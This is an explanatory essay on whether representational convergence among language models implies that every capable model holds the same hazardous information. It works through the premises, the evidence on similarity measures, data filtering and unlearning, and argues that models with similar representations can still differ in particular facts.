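# Does convergence between AI models mean that every capable model holds the same hazardous information?

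## The argument, step by step, and the terms it uses

Companies and research groups train large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They train them separately, on different but overlapping collections of text, yet the finished models resemble one another inside in that they tend to treat the same pairs of inputs as alike. Researchers call this resemblance representational convergence. The training text also includes some writing on dangerous subjects. From these two observations, people sometimes infer that if capable models are all turning into the same model, then each must hold the same dangerous facts, and safety measures added afterwards only cover them up.

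That inference is persuasive in large part because "converge" and "contain" can each mean more than one thing, so the definitions have to come first.

### What a model is made of

A language model is a calculation that takes in text, split into tokens (words or pieces of words), and gives a probability for every token that might come next. The numbers that determine the calculation are the model's parameters, or weights. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) used models with 6.9 billion parameters each, which is small by current standards.

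The parameters start out random. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, a program runs real text through the model, compares the model's prediction with the token that came next, and adjusts the parameters so that the right token would have scored a little higher. The models in *Deep Ignorance* were trained this way on 500 billion tokens, then on another 50 billion with a larger share of instructive and specialised text. Everything such a model can recall, whether about French rivers or organic chemistry, comes from these adjustments to its parameters. The facts aren't entered by hand or stored as a list that someone could read in the model's file.

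Post-training is the training that follows a model's initial training. Developers use it to turn a program that continues text into an assistant that follows instructions, and to teach it which requests to refuse. It can also add skill. The second International AI Safety Report, which the blog post *AI Safety* (2026) quotes, attributes a growing share of recent progress to techniques that developers apply after the initial training.

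A guardrail is a measure that limits what a finished model will output or who may use it. Examples include refusal training and measures outside the model, such as a monitor that screens requests and answers. The International AI Safety Report (2025), in an update on safeguards, describes developers combining measures across training, deployment and later monitoring, so that the failure of one does less damage. Data filtering is a different kind of measure. It removes chosen text before or during pretraining, which changes what the model learns from. The inference about dangerous facts does not cover data filtering.

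An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. The download doesn't include the monitors that the developer runs outside the model, so what the parameters contain matters much more.

The remaining term is "representation", which means a list of numbers that a model produces as it processes an input. Two models' lists may differ in length, so researchers compare them indirectly. They take a batch of inputs, work out for each model which inputs lie close together, and check whether the models agree. If both models place "otter" near "beaver" and far from "invoice", their representations align on those words. Representational convergence is the tendency of this agreement to grow as models become more capable. *Universality* (Yao and Feucht, 2024) stresses that the claim concerns the pattern of similarities, and that two models can share the pattern while their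 numbers differ.

### What makes information hazardous

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) gives the standard definition of an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of "true information that may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm". Because the information must be true, a model that confidently produces a wrong procedure has not given out hazardous information, though it may cause other kinds of trouble. The risk comes from dissemination, so a fact that is locked away is a hazard only to the extent that somebody may get access to it. Hazardous information, then, is true information that could help someone cause serious harm, whether or not anyone has yet passed it on.

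Bostrom also separates data hazards from idea hazards. A data hazard comes from specifics, such as a blueprint. An idea hazard comes from a general idea that may be all the guidance a well-prepared developer needs, because "the details can be figured out". The distinction applies to language models almost unchanged. A model either has or has not learned the contents of a particular blueprint, but a capable enough model might figure out the details of a general idea, as a prepared person could.

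Researchers can hardly publish tests full of real hazardous information, so they test proxy knowledge, which is related but harmless. O'Brien and colleagues used a public multiple-choice test of this kind, WMDP-Bio, which covers biology that overlaps with dangerous work. Results on a proxy are evidence about hazardous knowledge only if models acquire both in much the same way, which is plausible but still an assumption.

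### The representation version

Written out in full, the inference has four premises:

1. Sufficiently capable models converge in their representations.
2. Models that converge in their representations contain the same facts.
3. Hazardous facts are among the facts that they share.
4. Guardrails change what a model outputs and leave what it contains as it was.

Therefore all sufficiently capable models contain the same hazardous information, whatever guardrails their developers add.

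The representation version of the argument takes its first premise from *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024), which proposes that neural networks with different training data and objectives are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's cave. Images and texts are like shadows of a single world, and a model trained on enough of them recovers something of that world. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) offers a weaker reading, in which models come to share a statistical model of whatever generates their observations, with no further claim about reality itself. Phillip Isola, the senior author of the hypothesis, told Quanta Magazine (2026) that half of his field finds it obvious and the other half finds it obviously wrong. The dispute was still unresolved in October 2026, when *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi,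 Han and colleagues, 2026) sought to explain why different ways of measuring convergence give different results.

Premise 4, about guardrails, has the best support of the four. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) states that interventions on an already pretrained model do not remove the unwanted capability. *DANGERLENS* (2026) describes safety training as shaping how a model expresses its knowledge, and treats recognising a hazard and refusing to help with it as separate parts of the computation. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, also scores knowledge and refusal separately, because "a model may know hazardous facts and still refuse". However, some post-training methods target the model's knowledge and not only its output. Unlearning, for instance, alters a trained model so that it no longer shows certain knowledge. Whether this removes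 the knowledge or only suppresses it is an empirical question, and premise 4 should not settle it by definition.

Premise 3 is less certain than it looks. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), who work on Anthropic's models, observe that internet-scale training data includes information that could be dangerous in the wrong hands. This doesn't show that every model learned the dangerous parts, or that different models learned the same parts. A developer can also remove some of the text before training, as Chen and colleagues did.

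The argument depends mostly on premise 2, where the word "converge" is ambiguous. If it means that two models end up with identical representations, then it is at least plausible that they contain the same facts. Huh and colleagues write that two models cannot arrive at the same representation if they have access to fundamentally different information, so a defender could argue that complete convergence would require the same information. But Huh and colleagues report only that models' representations are similar, and they leave open how much the remaining difference matters. If "converge" means only "become more similar", premise 1 has evidence behind it, but premise 2 needs some additional reason why models with similar representations should contain identical facts. The argument works only if "converge" has the same meaning throughout.

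"Sufficiently capable" is also vague. Without a stated threshold, a defender of the claim can dismiss any model that lacks a given hazardous fact as not capable enough, so the claim cannot be tested.

### Who holds the representation version

No careful author seems to defend all four premises together. Huh and colleagues devote a section to the implications of convergence. They expect images to help train language models, text to help train vision models, and translation between the two to become easier. They also suggest that larger models may make fewer false statements and exaggerate the biases in their data less. The section does not mention hazardous facts. Jack Morris's essay *All AI Models Might Be The Same*, which The Republic of Agora (2025) reposted, is bolder in tone and predicts that models will grow more alike each year. But his subject is shared features, the patterns that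 models learn to pick out, and a feature that responds to place names is not a record of what happened in each place.

Even the critics of convergence address a different conclusion from the one about hazardous information. *An Ontology of Representations*, a long sceptical essay on the forum LessWrong, takes the usual inference from convergence to be the optimistic one that if AI systems come to categorise the world as people do, researchers will find them easier to interpret and to align with human aims. *Do AI systems learn the same view of the world?*, an account by the Swiss university EPFL of its own more limited findings, also mentions hopes that convergence would make systems easier to compare, combine or align.

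The closest thing to a defence of the representation version is a thread on OpenAI's community forum, *There Is Only One AI*. The original poster argues that the major systems solve the same mathematical problem on largely the same data, that they will level off once they have "exhausted the same data universe", and that people will then effectively have one AI spread over several companies. This is premise 1 plus something close to premise 2, and it doesn't mention hazards. The poster relies on shared data as much as on shared representations, and shared data is the better reason, because two models trained on the same page may both have learned what was on it, however they encode it. Several replies disputed the conclusion. One participant summed up the objection as "Same structure, different meaning", and another described models that his group deliberately trains on different material.

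### The capability version

A second argument, the capability version, leads to a similar conclusion without involving representations. Its proponents hold that a field's hazardous content is mostly ordinary knowledge of that field put together in a particular way, so any model competent enough in the field can work that content out, even if no text in its training data states it.

Some of them appear in O'Brien (2026), *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, a running thread of LessWrong posts by *Deep Ignorance*'s lead author. In reply to his summary of that paper, one commenter argued that a model could rebuild missing knowledge from first principles, using the same abilities that make it useful elsewhere, so developers can't remove those abilities without losing that usefulness. The commenter granted that language models had so far been poor at this kind of invention. Another thought that a model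 which knew plenty of chemistry and biology but still couldn't work out the missing knowledge could not be very smart. O'Brien has since moved closer to their view. He wrote in autumn 2026 that aggressive filtering "may work for a time, but it won't hold up as model capabilities ...", although he worries at least as much about people who supply the missing knowledge to a model later.

*Foundation models may exhibit staged progression in novel CBRN threat disclosure* (2025) comes close to the capability version in a more formal setting (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). In its tests, the smaller of two Anthropic models, Claude Haiku 3.5, could not reason about a certain threat even with an expert's guidance. Claude Sonnet 3.5 could, but only when the expert already knew what to look for. The paper also describes later stages, which it calls hypothetical, in which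 models would help experts without such guidance and eventually help unskilled people. The tests covered only two models, both now old. They also don't isolate reasoning, since the more capable model may simply have stored more of the relevant background.

Either version could be true while the other was false. If convergence gave every capable model the same facts, such as the contents of one telephone directory, the representation version would hold. The capability version would fail, because none of the models could work out a number that the printers had left out. Conversely, two models with quite different internal representations could both be good enough at arithmetic to multiply a pair of eight-digit numbers that appeared nowhere in their training text. They would reach the same answer through competence alone, so the capability version would hold and the representation version would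 fail.

*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) examined language models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and found that they represented their inputs in similar ways but reasoned differently. If that is right, two models with similar representations may not be able to derive the same things.

### Three meanings of "contain"

Both versions end in a claim about what models contain, and this claim could mean at least three things. The information may be stored in a model's parameters. It may be derivable from what the model has stored. Or it may be usable, meaning the model can apply it once somebody supplies it in the prompt.

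Take an invented town, Quillbeck, whose founders laid the first stone in 1742.

Model A was trained on many copies of a page about the town's history. When asked for the founding year, it answers "1742" without help, so it has stored the year. But Model A is a weak model and can't use this fact. Even when a prompt states the founding year and asks how old the town will be in 2042, it gets the subtraction wrong.

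Model B's training data did not include the year Quillbeck was founded, but it did include a newspaper report of Quillbeck's bicentenary in 1942. Model B can subtract, so the founding year is derivable for it.

Model C's training data included nothing about Quillbeck. Even if it is the most capable of the three models, it can only guess the founding year, because the year is an incompressible fact, meaning that it can't be derived from general knowledge of history or geography. A model must store the year itself or an equally specific fact that reveals it, as Model B did with the bicentenary. But if the town's brochure is pasted into the prompt, Model C will give the year, compute the anniversary and draft the mayor's speech.

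In the representation version, "contain" means stored: the facts are already in every capable model. In the capability version it means derivable, which makes that version far more plausible for Bostrom's idea hazards than for his data hazards. If the meaning shifts to usable, so that a model "contains" any information it could use once given it, the conclusion becomes nearly certain but has almost no content, because a good reader would then "contain" every book they might be handed.

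Usable information can still matter for safety. O'Brien and colleagues found that models without the stored proxy knowledge could exploit it when the prompt or a search tool provided it. At the time they thought this would help an attacker little, because a person with the search tool could read the results themselves. O'Brien now considers that a mistake, since he knows how to code and still gets enormous help from AI agents that run his experiments around the clock.

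## What studies of representational convergence measure and find

Huh and colleagues, whose Platonic Representation Hypothesis is the source of premise 1, cite earlier evidence that separately trained networks resemble one another. In a 2015 study they cite, Lenc and Vedaldi joined the front part of one image-recognition network to the back part of another through a small learned adapter. The combined network still performed well, even when one network had learned from photographs of objects and the other from photographs of places. Huh and colleagues went further and claimed that the resemblance grows with capability, even across modalities, meaning kinds of data such as images and text.

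### Scoring how alike two models are

A model represents an input x as a list of numbers, f(x). Multiplying two inputs' lists entry by entry and adding up the results gives a measure of their similarity, the inner product ⟨f(x₁), f(x₂)⟩. The model's kernel is the function that assigns this inner product to every pair of inputs. For a batch of 1,000 images, the kernel is a table with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, however long the lists are, so two models' kernels can be compared even if their lists differ in length.

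There are many ways to compare two such tables, and much of the later dispute is about which one to use. Huh and colleagues mostly used the mutual nearest-neighbour score. For each input i, take the k inputs that lie closest to it in the first model, N₁(i), and the k that lie closest in the second, N₂(i). Count the inputs that appear in both sets, divide by k, and average over all n inputs:

score = (1/n) Σᵢ |N₁(i) ∩ N₂(i)| / k

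Suppose two tiny models, P and Q, encode each word as a single number, so nearness is distance along a line, and let k be 2.

| Word | Position in P | Two nearest in P | Position in Q | Two nearest in Q | Shared |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| otter | 0 | beaver, salmon | 20 | salmon, beaver | 2 of 2 |
| beaver | 1 | otter, salmon | 25 | salmon, otter | 2 of 2 |
| salmon | 3 | beaver, otter | 21 | otter, beaver | 2 of 2 |
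| invoice | 10 | receipt, salmon | 43 | receipt, beaver | 1 of 2 |
| receipt | 12 | invoice, salmon | 40 | invoice, beaver | 1 of 2 |

The score is (1 + 1 + 1 + ½ + ½) / 5 = 0.8. That sounds high, but two unrelated models would average k/(n − 1), which is 0.5 here. And if k is 1 instead of 2, the score of the same two models drops to 0.4, because P puts the otter next to the beaver while Q puts it next to the salmon. With k at 2 this difference is invisible, since each animal has only two other animals to be near. (The positions themselves are nothing alike in P and Q, and the score ignores that too.)

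### The experiments of 2024

In their first experiment, Huh and colleagues rated 78 vision models by how many of 19 image-classification tasks each could solve. They counted a task as solved if the model reached at least 80% of the best model's performance on it. They then grouped the models by this rating and computed the neighbour score within each group, with k = 10, on 1,000 photographs of scenes from Places-365. The models that solved the most tasks were the most alike, and the weak ones varied.

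However, 49 of the 78 models share one small architecture and one training objective and differ mainly in their training images, so the 78 are not a balanced sample of vision models.

The second experiment compared vision models with language models, which is harder because the two take different inputs. Huh and colleagues ran 1,024 Wikipedia images through a vision model and their captions through a language model, then checked whether each image's neighbours matched its caption's neighbours. A network produces a different list of numbers at each layer, and nobody knows in advance which layers of the two models correspond, so they scored every pair of layers and kept the highest score. They also had to reduce each caption to a single list. Averaging over all the caption's tokens worked, but using only the last token gave no strong signal.

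Language models that were better at predicting text had higher scores with the vision models, and the relationship was roughly linear. Language models with higher scores also did better on tests of common sense and school mathematics.

However, the highest score was only about 0.16 out of 1. With k = 10, an average of fewer than two of an image's ten neighbours were also neighbours of its caption. Chance would give about 0.01, so the resemblance is real. Huh and colleagues explicitly leave open whether the missing 0.84 is mostly noise or mostly genuine difference.

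### Why models might converge

Huh and colleagues propose three causes of convergence. The first is the number of tasks. Many different representations are good enough for telling cats from dogs, but far fewer also work for judging distances and naming plants. Predicting text from the whole internet involves an enormous range of tasks, so few representations would work for all of them. The second cause is capacity. If a best representation exists, two small models may be unable to express it and may learn different approximations, whereas two large models can both get close to it. The third is a preference for simple solutions. A large network could fit its data in countless convoluted ways, but in practice deep networks tend towards simple fits, and Huh and colleagues suggest that this tendency gets stronger with size.

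These pressures are plausible but have not been measured, and they apply to general-purpose models. Huh and colleagues accept that a system for predicting protein structures and one for keeping a car in its lane might have little in common. They also mention that researchers tend to want human-like systems and to build whatever runs well on the available hardware, which would make models more alike whatever the world was like. Ramidi and Scharp point out in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) that the three pressures would explain why similarity increases, but not why separately trained models have any structure in common to begin with.

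### A world in which convergence is provable

Huh and colleagues argue mathematically that, in an idealised world, certain learners must end up with the same kernel. They offer that kernel as one candidate for what real models are converging to.

Huh and colleagues model the world as a sequence of discrete events. Learners see only observations of these events, such as a camera's image or a writer's sentence. Huh and colleagues assume that every observation is bijective, meaning that different events always produce different observations, so anyone with the observation could in principle recover the event exactly.

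Now take a learner that sees only images. It receives them in pairs. In some pairs the two images come from nearby moments, and in the rest someone has picked them independently. The learner has to tell the two sorts of pair apart, and its answer has to take the form of an inner product between its representations of the two images. (Researchers call this a contrastive learner.) Write p for the share of pairs that come from nearby moments, P(a,b) for the probability that images a and b occur close together, and P(a) and P(b) for their separate probabilities. The odds that the pair (a,b) comes from nearby moments are then

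p · P(a,b) / [(1 − p) · P(a) · P(b)]

and the logarithm of these odds is

log [P(a,b) / (P(a) · P(b))] + log [p / (1 − p)].

The left-hand term is the pointwise mutual information, or PMI, of a and b. It measures how much more often two things occur together than they would by chance. If snow and skis each appear in 10% of moments and appear together in 5%, then P(a,b) / (P(a) · P(b)) is 0.05 / 0.01 = 5, and the PMI is log 5, or about 1.6. The PMI of two unrelated things is zero. The right-hand term is the same for every pair, so the best possible learner has a kernel equal to PMI plus a constant.

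The last step uses the bijection. Each event has exactly one image, so two images occur together as often as the corresponding events, and images and events have the same PMI table. The same is true of sentences and events. A learner trained only on images and one trained only on sentences therefore arrive at the same kernel, up to a constant.

The argument assumes that both learners have ample data, optimise almost perfectly, and observe the same events with the same frequencies. Two companies with different training collections can't guarantee the last of these. A table of inner products can reproduce the PMI table only if the world is smooth enough in a technical sense, a condition that Huh and colleagues call "somewhat strict". The proof covers contrastive learners. For large language models, which learn by predicting the next token, Huh and colleagues point to related results.

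Real data most obviously violates the bijection assumption. "A dog on a beach" correctly describes thousands of different photographs, and no photograph conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech", an example Huh and colleagues credit to a reviewer. They suggest that when observations lose information, two models will align only up to a limit that depends on how much information their inputs share. In a small test, longer and more detailed captions raised the alignment score between language and vision models.

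"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" also tests the PMI idea on colours. It arranges colours by how often they tend to occur within four pixels of each other in a set of small photographs. The arrangement roughly matched both human colour perception and the arrangement of 20 colour words in two language models. Colour is an unusually easy case, though, and even where the whole argument holds, the learners share a table of how often pairs of things occur together, which is not the same as a stock of particular facts.

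### Correcting the scores

Two unrelated models should have a similarity of zero, but on most measures they score higher. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, trace this to the width of large models (the length of the lists) and their depth (the number of layers). Some measures, such as centred kernel alignment (CKA), compare the two kernels as wholes, and on these even random lists look similar if they are long relative to the number of test inputs. Depth matters when a study scores every pair of layers and keeps the best result, because two 12-layer models give 144 chances of a high score by luck, and two 48-layer models give 2,304. Since more capable models tend to be wider and deeper, similarity would appear to rise with capability even if the models weren't converging.

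Their correction is to measure what luck alone would produce. They shuffle the data so that captions no longer belong to their images, and repeat the whole comparison, including the choice of the best pair of layers. After many shuffles they take the score that only 5% of the shuffled comparisons exceed, and make that the new zero:

corrected score = (observed − threshold) / (1 − threshold)

Anything below the threshold counts as zero, and a perfect match still scores 1.

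Gröger and colleagues then reran the image–caption experiment on 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correction reduced the correlation between the CKA score and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45. For another whole-table measure, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39. For the mutual nearest-neighbour score, it stayed near 0.85, because that score's chance level depends on k and n and not on the width of the models. Agreement on the actual distances between neighbours did not persist after the correction. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models converge on which inputs are near each other. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's student, who wrote about relations. They present it as a refinement of the Platonic hypothesis, not a refutation, because matching neighbours are necessary but not sufficient for a complete match.

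In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) argue that this is the wrong distinction. The measures that failed the correction were global, but they also depended on exact numerical distances, so either property could explain the failure. To separate the two, You and colleagues built a global measure that uses distances but doesn't depend on their exact values. For each model, they find the set of links with the shortest total length that connects all 1,024 inputs into one network, then count how many links two models share. After the same correction, this measure generally rose with capability, as the neighbour score did, and the two measures ranked the 204 pairs of models almost identically (a rank correlation of 0.968).

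They then added distances back in. When they reduced the credit for a shared neighbour by roughly 60% for every 10% mismatch in distance, the neighbour score kept 39% of its value. At a setting ten times stricter, it kept about 6%. A stricter test always gives lower scores, but the rise with capability also flattened out, which is more informative. As these language models improved, they increasingly matched vision models on which items are neighbours, but much less on how far apart items are.

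*Native Geometry vs. Linear Recoverability* (October 2026) compares model representations of images of the same objects from two astronomical surveys, first as they stand and then after fitting a simple map from one set of representations to the other. With larger models, the match after fitting grew more than the match before it. This suggests that, as models get larger, their representations become easier to translate into one another faster than they become alike.

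### What happens with millions of images

In a set of 1,024 images, the ten nearest neighbours of a picture of a car may simply be the only ten vehicles. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) tests how much of the original result comes from using such a small set. It keeps the same 1,024 queries but lets the models search for neighbours among far more images and captions. The vision model and language model scored 0.135 with 1,024 candidates and 0.008 with 15 million. With millions of candidates, the vision model finds a car in the same pose, whereas the language model finds a caption about the same make of car, and these are rarely the same item.

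Matching ten neighbours out of 15 million is a much stricter test than matching ten out of 1,024, and the score stayed stable when Koepke and colleagues let k grow with the collection so that it always covered the nearest 1%. But two models with the same representation would agree at every level of detail. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models came much closer to this, with scores between 0.35 and 0.62 on the same enlarged collections, so the measure itself does not explain the collapse. The collapse also matters for the disagreement between Gröger and colleagues and You and colleagues, because both groups used the original 1,024 pairs. Koepke and colleagues argue that at that size, even the ten nearest neighbours reflect only broad categories.

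Koepke and colleagues also tested Huh and colleagues' prediction that stronger language models would keep aligning better with vision models. They repeated the original set-up with 55 language models, including recent ones. When they measured the language models' strength with tests of general knowledge and reasoning, the recent models did not follow the older models' trend, and alignment levelled off. The trend partly continued on two measures closer to plain text prediction. They kept the vision models fixed, so alignment might rise again with better vision models.

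### Whether similarity means a shared picture of reality

None of these measurements shows what a representation is about. *The Concept of Representation in ML* illustrates this with a problem from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Suppose an internal state occurs whenever a system sees a dog, and also when it sees a horse in poor light. The state might represent dogs, with an occasional mistake, or it might represent dogs-or-badly-lit-horses. Correlation alone can't settle which, and similarity scores measure only correlation. Two models that both classify badly lit horses as dogs would match perfectly even though both are wrong. The paper argues that one has to look at what the rest of the system uses a state for to say what it represents.

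The paper also cites the correction by Gröger and colleagues as a sign that the alignment may be partly spurious. That is fair for the whole-table measures, but Huh and colleagues based most of their case on the neighbour score, which the correction left almost unchanged.

Ramidi and Scharp accept that different models share a structure, and they accept the evidence that the shared part is growing. They reject the further claim that models are converging on the fundamental structure of reality. The word "dragon" sits near "serpent" and "monster" in English, its Portuguese counterpart sits near the counterparts of those words, and pictures of dragons fall into a similar pattern. Dragons don't exist, so these representations can't be converging on anything in reality. "Hot" and "cold" are a subtler case. The same lukewarm water feels cold to a hand that was just in warm water and hot to one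 that was just in cold water, which suggests that such words describe our experience at least as much as the water.

One proposed explanation, simpler than the Platonic one, is that models come to resemble one another because they learn from human material. Things that occur together in people's experience also occur together in their writing and pictures, and models pick up these patterns.

Premise 1 still holds, because it requires only that models converge, not that they converge on the truth. But the reason they converge matters for the larger argument. If reality made models alike, a developer's choice of training text would make little difference in the long run, whereas a resemblance that comes from a common human record may well depend on how much of that record each model was trained on.

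### Models that predict what happens next

A world model is a system that predicts how an environment will change after an action, such as where a block will end up if a robot pushes it. In *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained several world models in five simulated environments, including a maze and a piece of rope. Each model combined a different ready-made vision network with a predictor, the part that makes the predictions, and the study tested whether the predictors would become similar despite the different vision networks. They generally did when the vision networks were transformers, the architecture behind most current language models. After one pass through the training data, the predictors were usually less alike than the vision networks that fed them, but by the tenth pass they had regained much of the similarity. Li and colleagues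 could also splice layers of one predictor into another using small adapters, and for several pairs the combined model still planned well.

The exception was the world model that used a ResNet, an older, convolutional design. Its similarity to the others stayed low throughout. Its poor planning might explain this in most of the environments, but not in the maze, where it succeeded 76% of the time, slightly more often than three of the transformer-based versions. Li and colleagues conclude that architecture is a strong constraint and that similarity is partly independent of skill. Even the positive result is a mild test of convergence, since all the predictors had the same design and training objective.

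### What premise 1 can claim today

The question of hazardous information calls for comparisons between language models, but researchers have done much more work comparing images with text. The limited evidence on language models favours premise 1. Koepke and colleagues gave six language models detailed descriptions of photographs and compared descriptions within a single category, where the differences are small. For each model, they ranked the pairs of descriptions from most to least alike. Rankings from different model families had correlations of 0.94 to 0.98, where 1 would be an identical order. Ramidi and Scharp also report that Jha and colleagues translated the representations of one text model into those of another without any matched examples. The best translations scored about 0.92, where 1 is a perfect match.

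The scores of 0.94 to 0.98 are high, and they deserve more weight in this argument than the famous 0.16, which comes from comparing captions with pictures. But they cover only six models at one point in time, so they don't show that language models become more alike as they become more capable. The inputs were descriptions of everyday things, and *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) stresses that similarity depends on the test inputs as well as on the models. The same scores may not hold for other inputs, such as the entries in a railway timetable. The language models in most of the other experiments belong to the BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA families, whose first versions date from 2022 and 2023. Researchers need access to a model's internal numbers to make these comparisons, which rules out most of the leading commercial systems.

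*From Plato to Aristotle* proposes describing what two models share by the whole set of comparisons they pass. By that standard, premise 1 is well supported for language models trained on broadly similar text, if it means that they arrange ordinary descriptions in nearly the same order. Between language models and vision models, it holds only for broad categories, and similarity may have stopped rising with capability. None of these experiments found two separately trained models with the same representation.

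## Why similar representations can hold different facts

Premise 2 infers that models with similar representations hold the same facts. The hypothesis behind the premise weakens this inference, because Huh and colleagues expect models to align only as far as their shared information and capacity allow. For instance, touch can convey an object's shape but not its colour, so a model that learned only from touch couldn't match the way a camera-trained model arranges colours.

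The paper leaves open whether this limit matters in practice. It cites CLIP, which still does very well on many purely visual tasks even though its training rewards it for keeping only what images and captions have in common. But a model can do well on most tasks and still lack a particular fact that was in the unshared information.

On this account, models converge fully only if they already have the same information. If a developer removes every trace of a fact from one model's training text, the hypothesis predicts that this model will not fully match the others, not that it will learn the fact anyway. A defender of premise 2 who takes "converge" to mean "become identical" would first have to show that the models had the same information, which is close to what the argument is meant to prove.

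If "converge" means only "become similar", everything depends on how different two models' facts can be while the models still count as similar.

### One missing fact among a thousand inputs

Two models could agree on everything except that one never learned that the founders of Quillbeck, the invented town used earlier, laid its first stone in 1742. A researcher could test both models on 1,000 sentences with the mutual nearest-neighbour score, which is the average share of each input's k nearest neighbours that the two models have in common, with k set to 10.

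One of the sentences mentions "the town of 1742" without naming it. The informed model places this sentence among ten others about Quillbeck. The uninformed model places it among sentences about eighteenth-century building, so the two models share none of its ten neighbours. The ten Quillbeck sentences each lose one shared neighbour, because in the uninformed model some other sentence has taken its place. The remaining 989 sentences match perfectly:

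score = (989 × 1 + 10 × 0.9 + 1 × 0) / 1,000 = 0.998

If ten of the building sentences also swapped one neighbour each, the score would still be 0.997. The pairs of language models that Koepke and colleagues tested scored far lower, so they could have many differences of this size. If none of the 1,000 sentences concerned Quillbeck, the two models would score exactly 1.

An average over inputs can't establish that two models share any one fact. The neighbour score is an average, and so, less obviously, is centred kernel alignment (CKA), the whole-table measure. Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024) show this in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* using readouts. A readout is a weighted sum of a model's internal numbers, fitted to recover a property of the input, such as whether a sentence is about a town. For any property, one can fit the best readout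 for each of two models and check how far the readouts agree. The paper's proof shows that CKA is this agreement averaged over a wide range of properties, then scaled so that a perfect match scores 1. The researchers define a separate quantity for the worst case, the property on which the two models agree least.

Two models' representations can be very similar on average even when a particular property is recoverable from only one of them. If each model tells inputs apart along 100 independent, equally strong directions, and the two models share 99 of these, their CKA is 0.99. The first model's readout recovers a property that lies along its one unshared direction, but the second model's best readout of that property is zero for every input.

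(The reverse inference fails too. Harvey and colleagues cite earlier work in which networks of different designs solved the same task in similar ways but had different representational geometry. A low score therefore doesn't show that two models know different things.)

A stricter measure of alignment would catch more differences between models, but it could still miss a fact that only one of them holds. Shi and colleagues call one test of alignment stronger than another if every pair of models that passes the first also passes the second. They rank agreement on all distances, which is what the hypothesis claims, at the top, and the neighbour score, which supplies the evidence for the hypothesis, near the bottom. Even the strongest test only compares how two models arrange a chosen set of inputs. If a fact doesn't affect how either model arranges those inputs, no test in the ranking can detect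 that one of the models lacks it.

### The point of convergence depends on the data

The mathematical argument for convergence gives a reason to doubt that these gaps would close if the models kept growing. In that argument, an ideal learner approaches a table of pointwise mutual information (PMI), which depends entirely on how often things occur together in the learner's own observations.

Take a million short windows of text. "Quillbeck" occurs in 1,000 of them, "1742" in another 1,000, and 100 of these windows contain both. Each term then has a probability of 1 in 1,000, and the two occur together in 1 window in 10,000:

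PMI = ln [0.0001 / (0.001 × 0.001)] = ln 100 ≈ 4.6

Now a developer deletes 99 of the 100 windows that contain both. Each term remains in 901 of the 999,901 windows left, and the two occur together in one:

PMI = ln [(1 / 999,901) / (901 / 999,901)²] ≈ ln 1.23 ≈ 0.2

Before the deletion, the two terms occurred together 100 times as often as chance predicts, and afterwards only about 1.2 times. For this pair, an ideal learner converges to the natural log of that ratio, which is 4.6 for the full text and 0.2 for the filtered text. Making the second learner larger, or training it longer on the same text, brings it closer to 0.2. The theorem's condition of equal frequencies fails because the developer deliberately changed one of them.

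The deletion would barely affect a similarity score. With a vocabulary of 25,000 words, the PMI table contains about 312 million different word pairs. The deletion changes the value for one pair a lot and for most of the others very little.

A model can learn about reality only through its training data, and filtering deliberately removes some of that data. A defender might point out that the hypothesis concerns the reality behind the text, and that deleting text doesn't change the history of Quillbeck. That is true, but deleting text can limit what a model learns about that history.

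Even if two models learned the same PMI, they might not have learned the same fact. A PMI of 4.6 between "Quillbeck" and "1742" fits a town that was founded that year as well as it fits one that burned down. Large language models can tell a founding from a fire because they learn much more than which pairs of words occur together. But they learn the difference from sentences that describe one or the other, and two developers may not have kept the same sentences in their training data.

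### Encoding a question and producing its answer

Suppose someone asks both models what year Quillbeck's founders laid the first stone. Each model turns the question into a representation as it passes through the layers. Both representations can encode that the question is about a town, concerns a beginning, and calls for a year as the answer. Both also lie near the representations of similar questions about other towns. So far, everything in them comes from the wording of the question and general competence in English.

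To produce "1742", a model also needs parameters that connect this town and this event with this year. The informed model acquired them in training. The uninformed model encodes the question just as well but lacks those parameters, so it will produce a plausible year or answer "I don't know". Comparing how the two models represent the question doesn't measure that connection.

The missing connection may still make the two models differ in their last layers, where the informed model's representation should begin to reflect the answer. But Huh and colleagues' score kept only the best match between any two layers, so it could come from the middle of both models and miss a difference near the end.

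*One Modality to Forget Them All* (2026) measures a related effect in models that take both images and text. It compares each model before and after unlearning, which here meant training the model to stop producing harmful answers. In one experiment with LLaVA, the unlearning used only text, yet the success rate of harmful requests made through images fell from 86% to 1%. The model's representations of those visual inputs barely changed, with a CKA similarity of 0.95 before and after unlearning. Across the experiments, representations generally stayed almost the same through the early and middle layers and changed sharply in the final ones.

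LLaVA was the exception, however. In the other five combinations of model and experiment, larger effects on outputs came with larger changes in representations. A model can also stop giving an answer without losing the knowledge behind it, so the LLaVA result shows only that similar representations can lead to very different outputs.

Stitching, which Lenc and Vedaldi tried in 2015, joins two networks with an adapter. If the combined network works, that doesn't mean the two networks captured much the same information. In *Functional Alignment Can Mislead* (2025), Smith, Mannering and Marcu successfully stitched networks trained for entirely different tasks, on different kinds of data, into image classifiers. They could even stitch in random noise, as long as the noise came in clusters.

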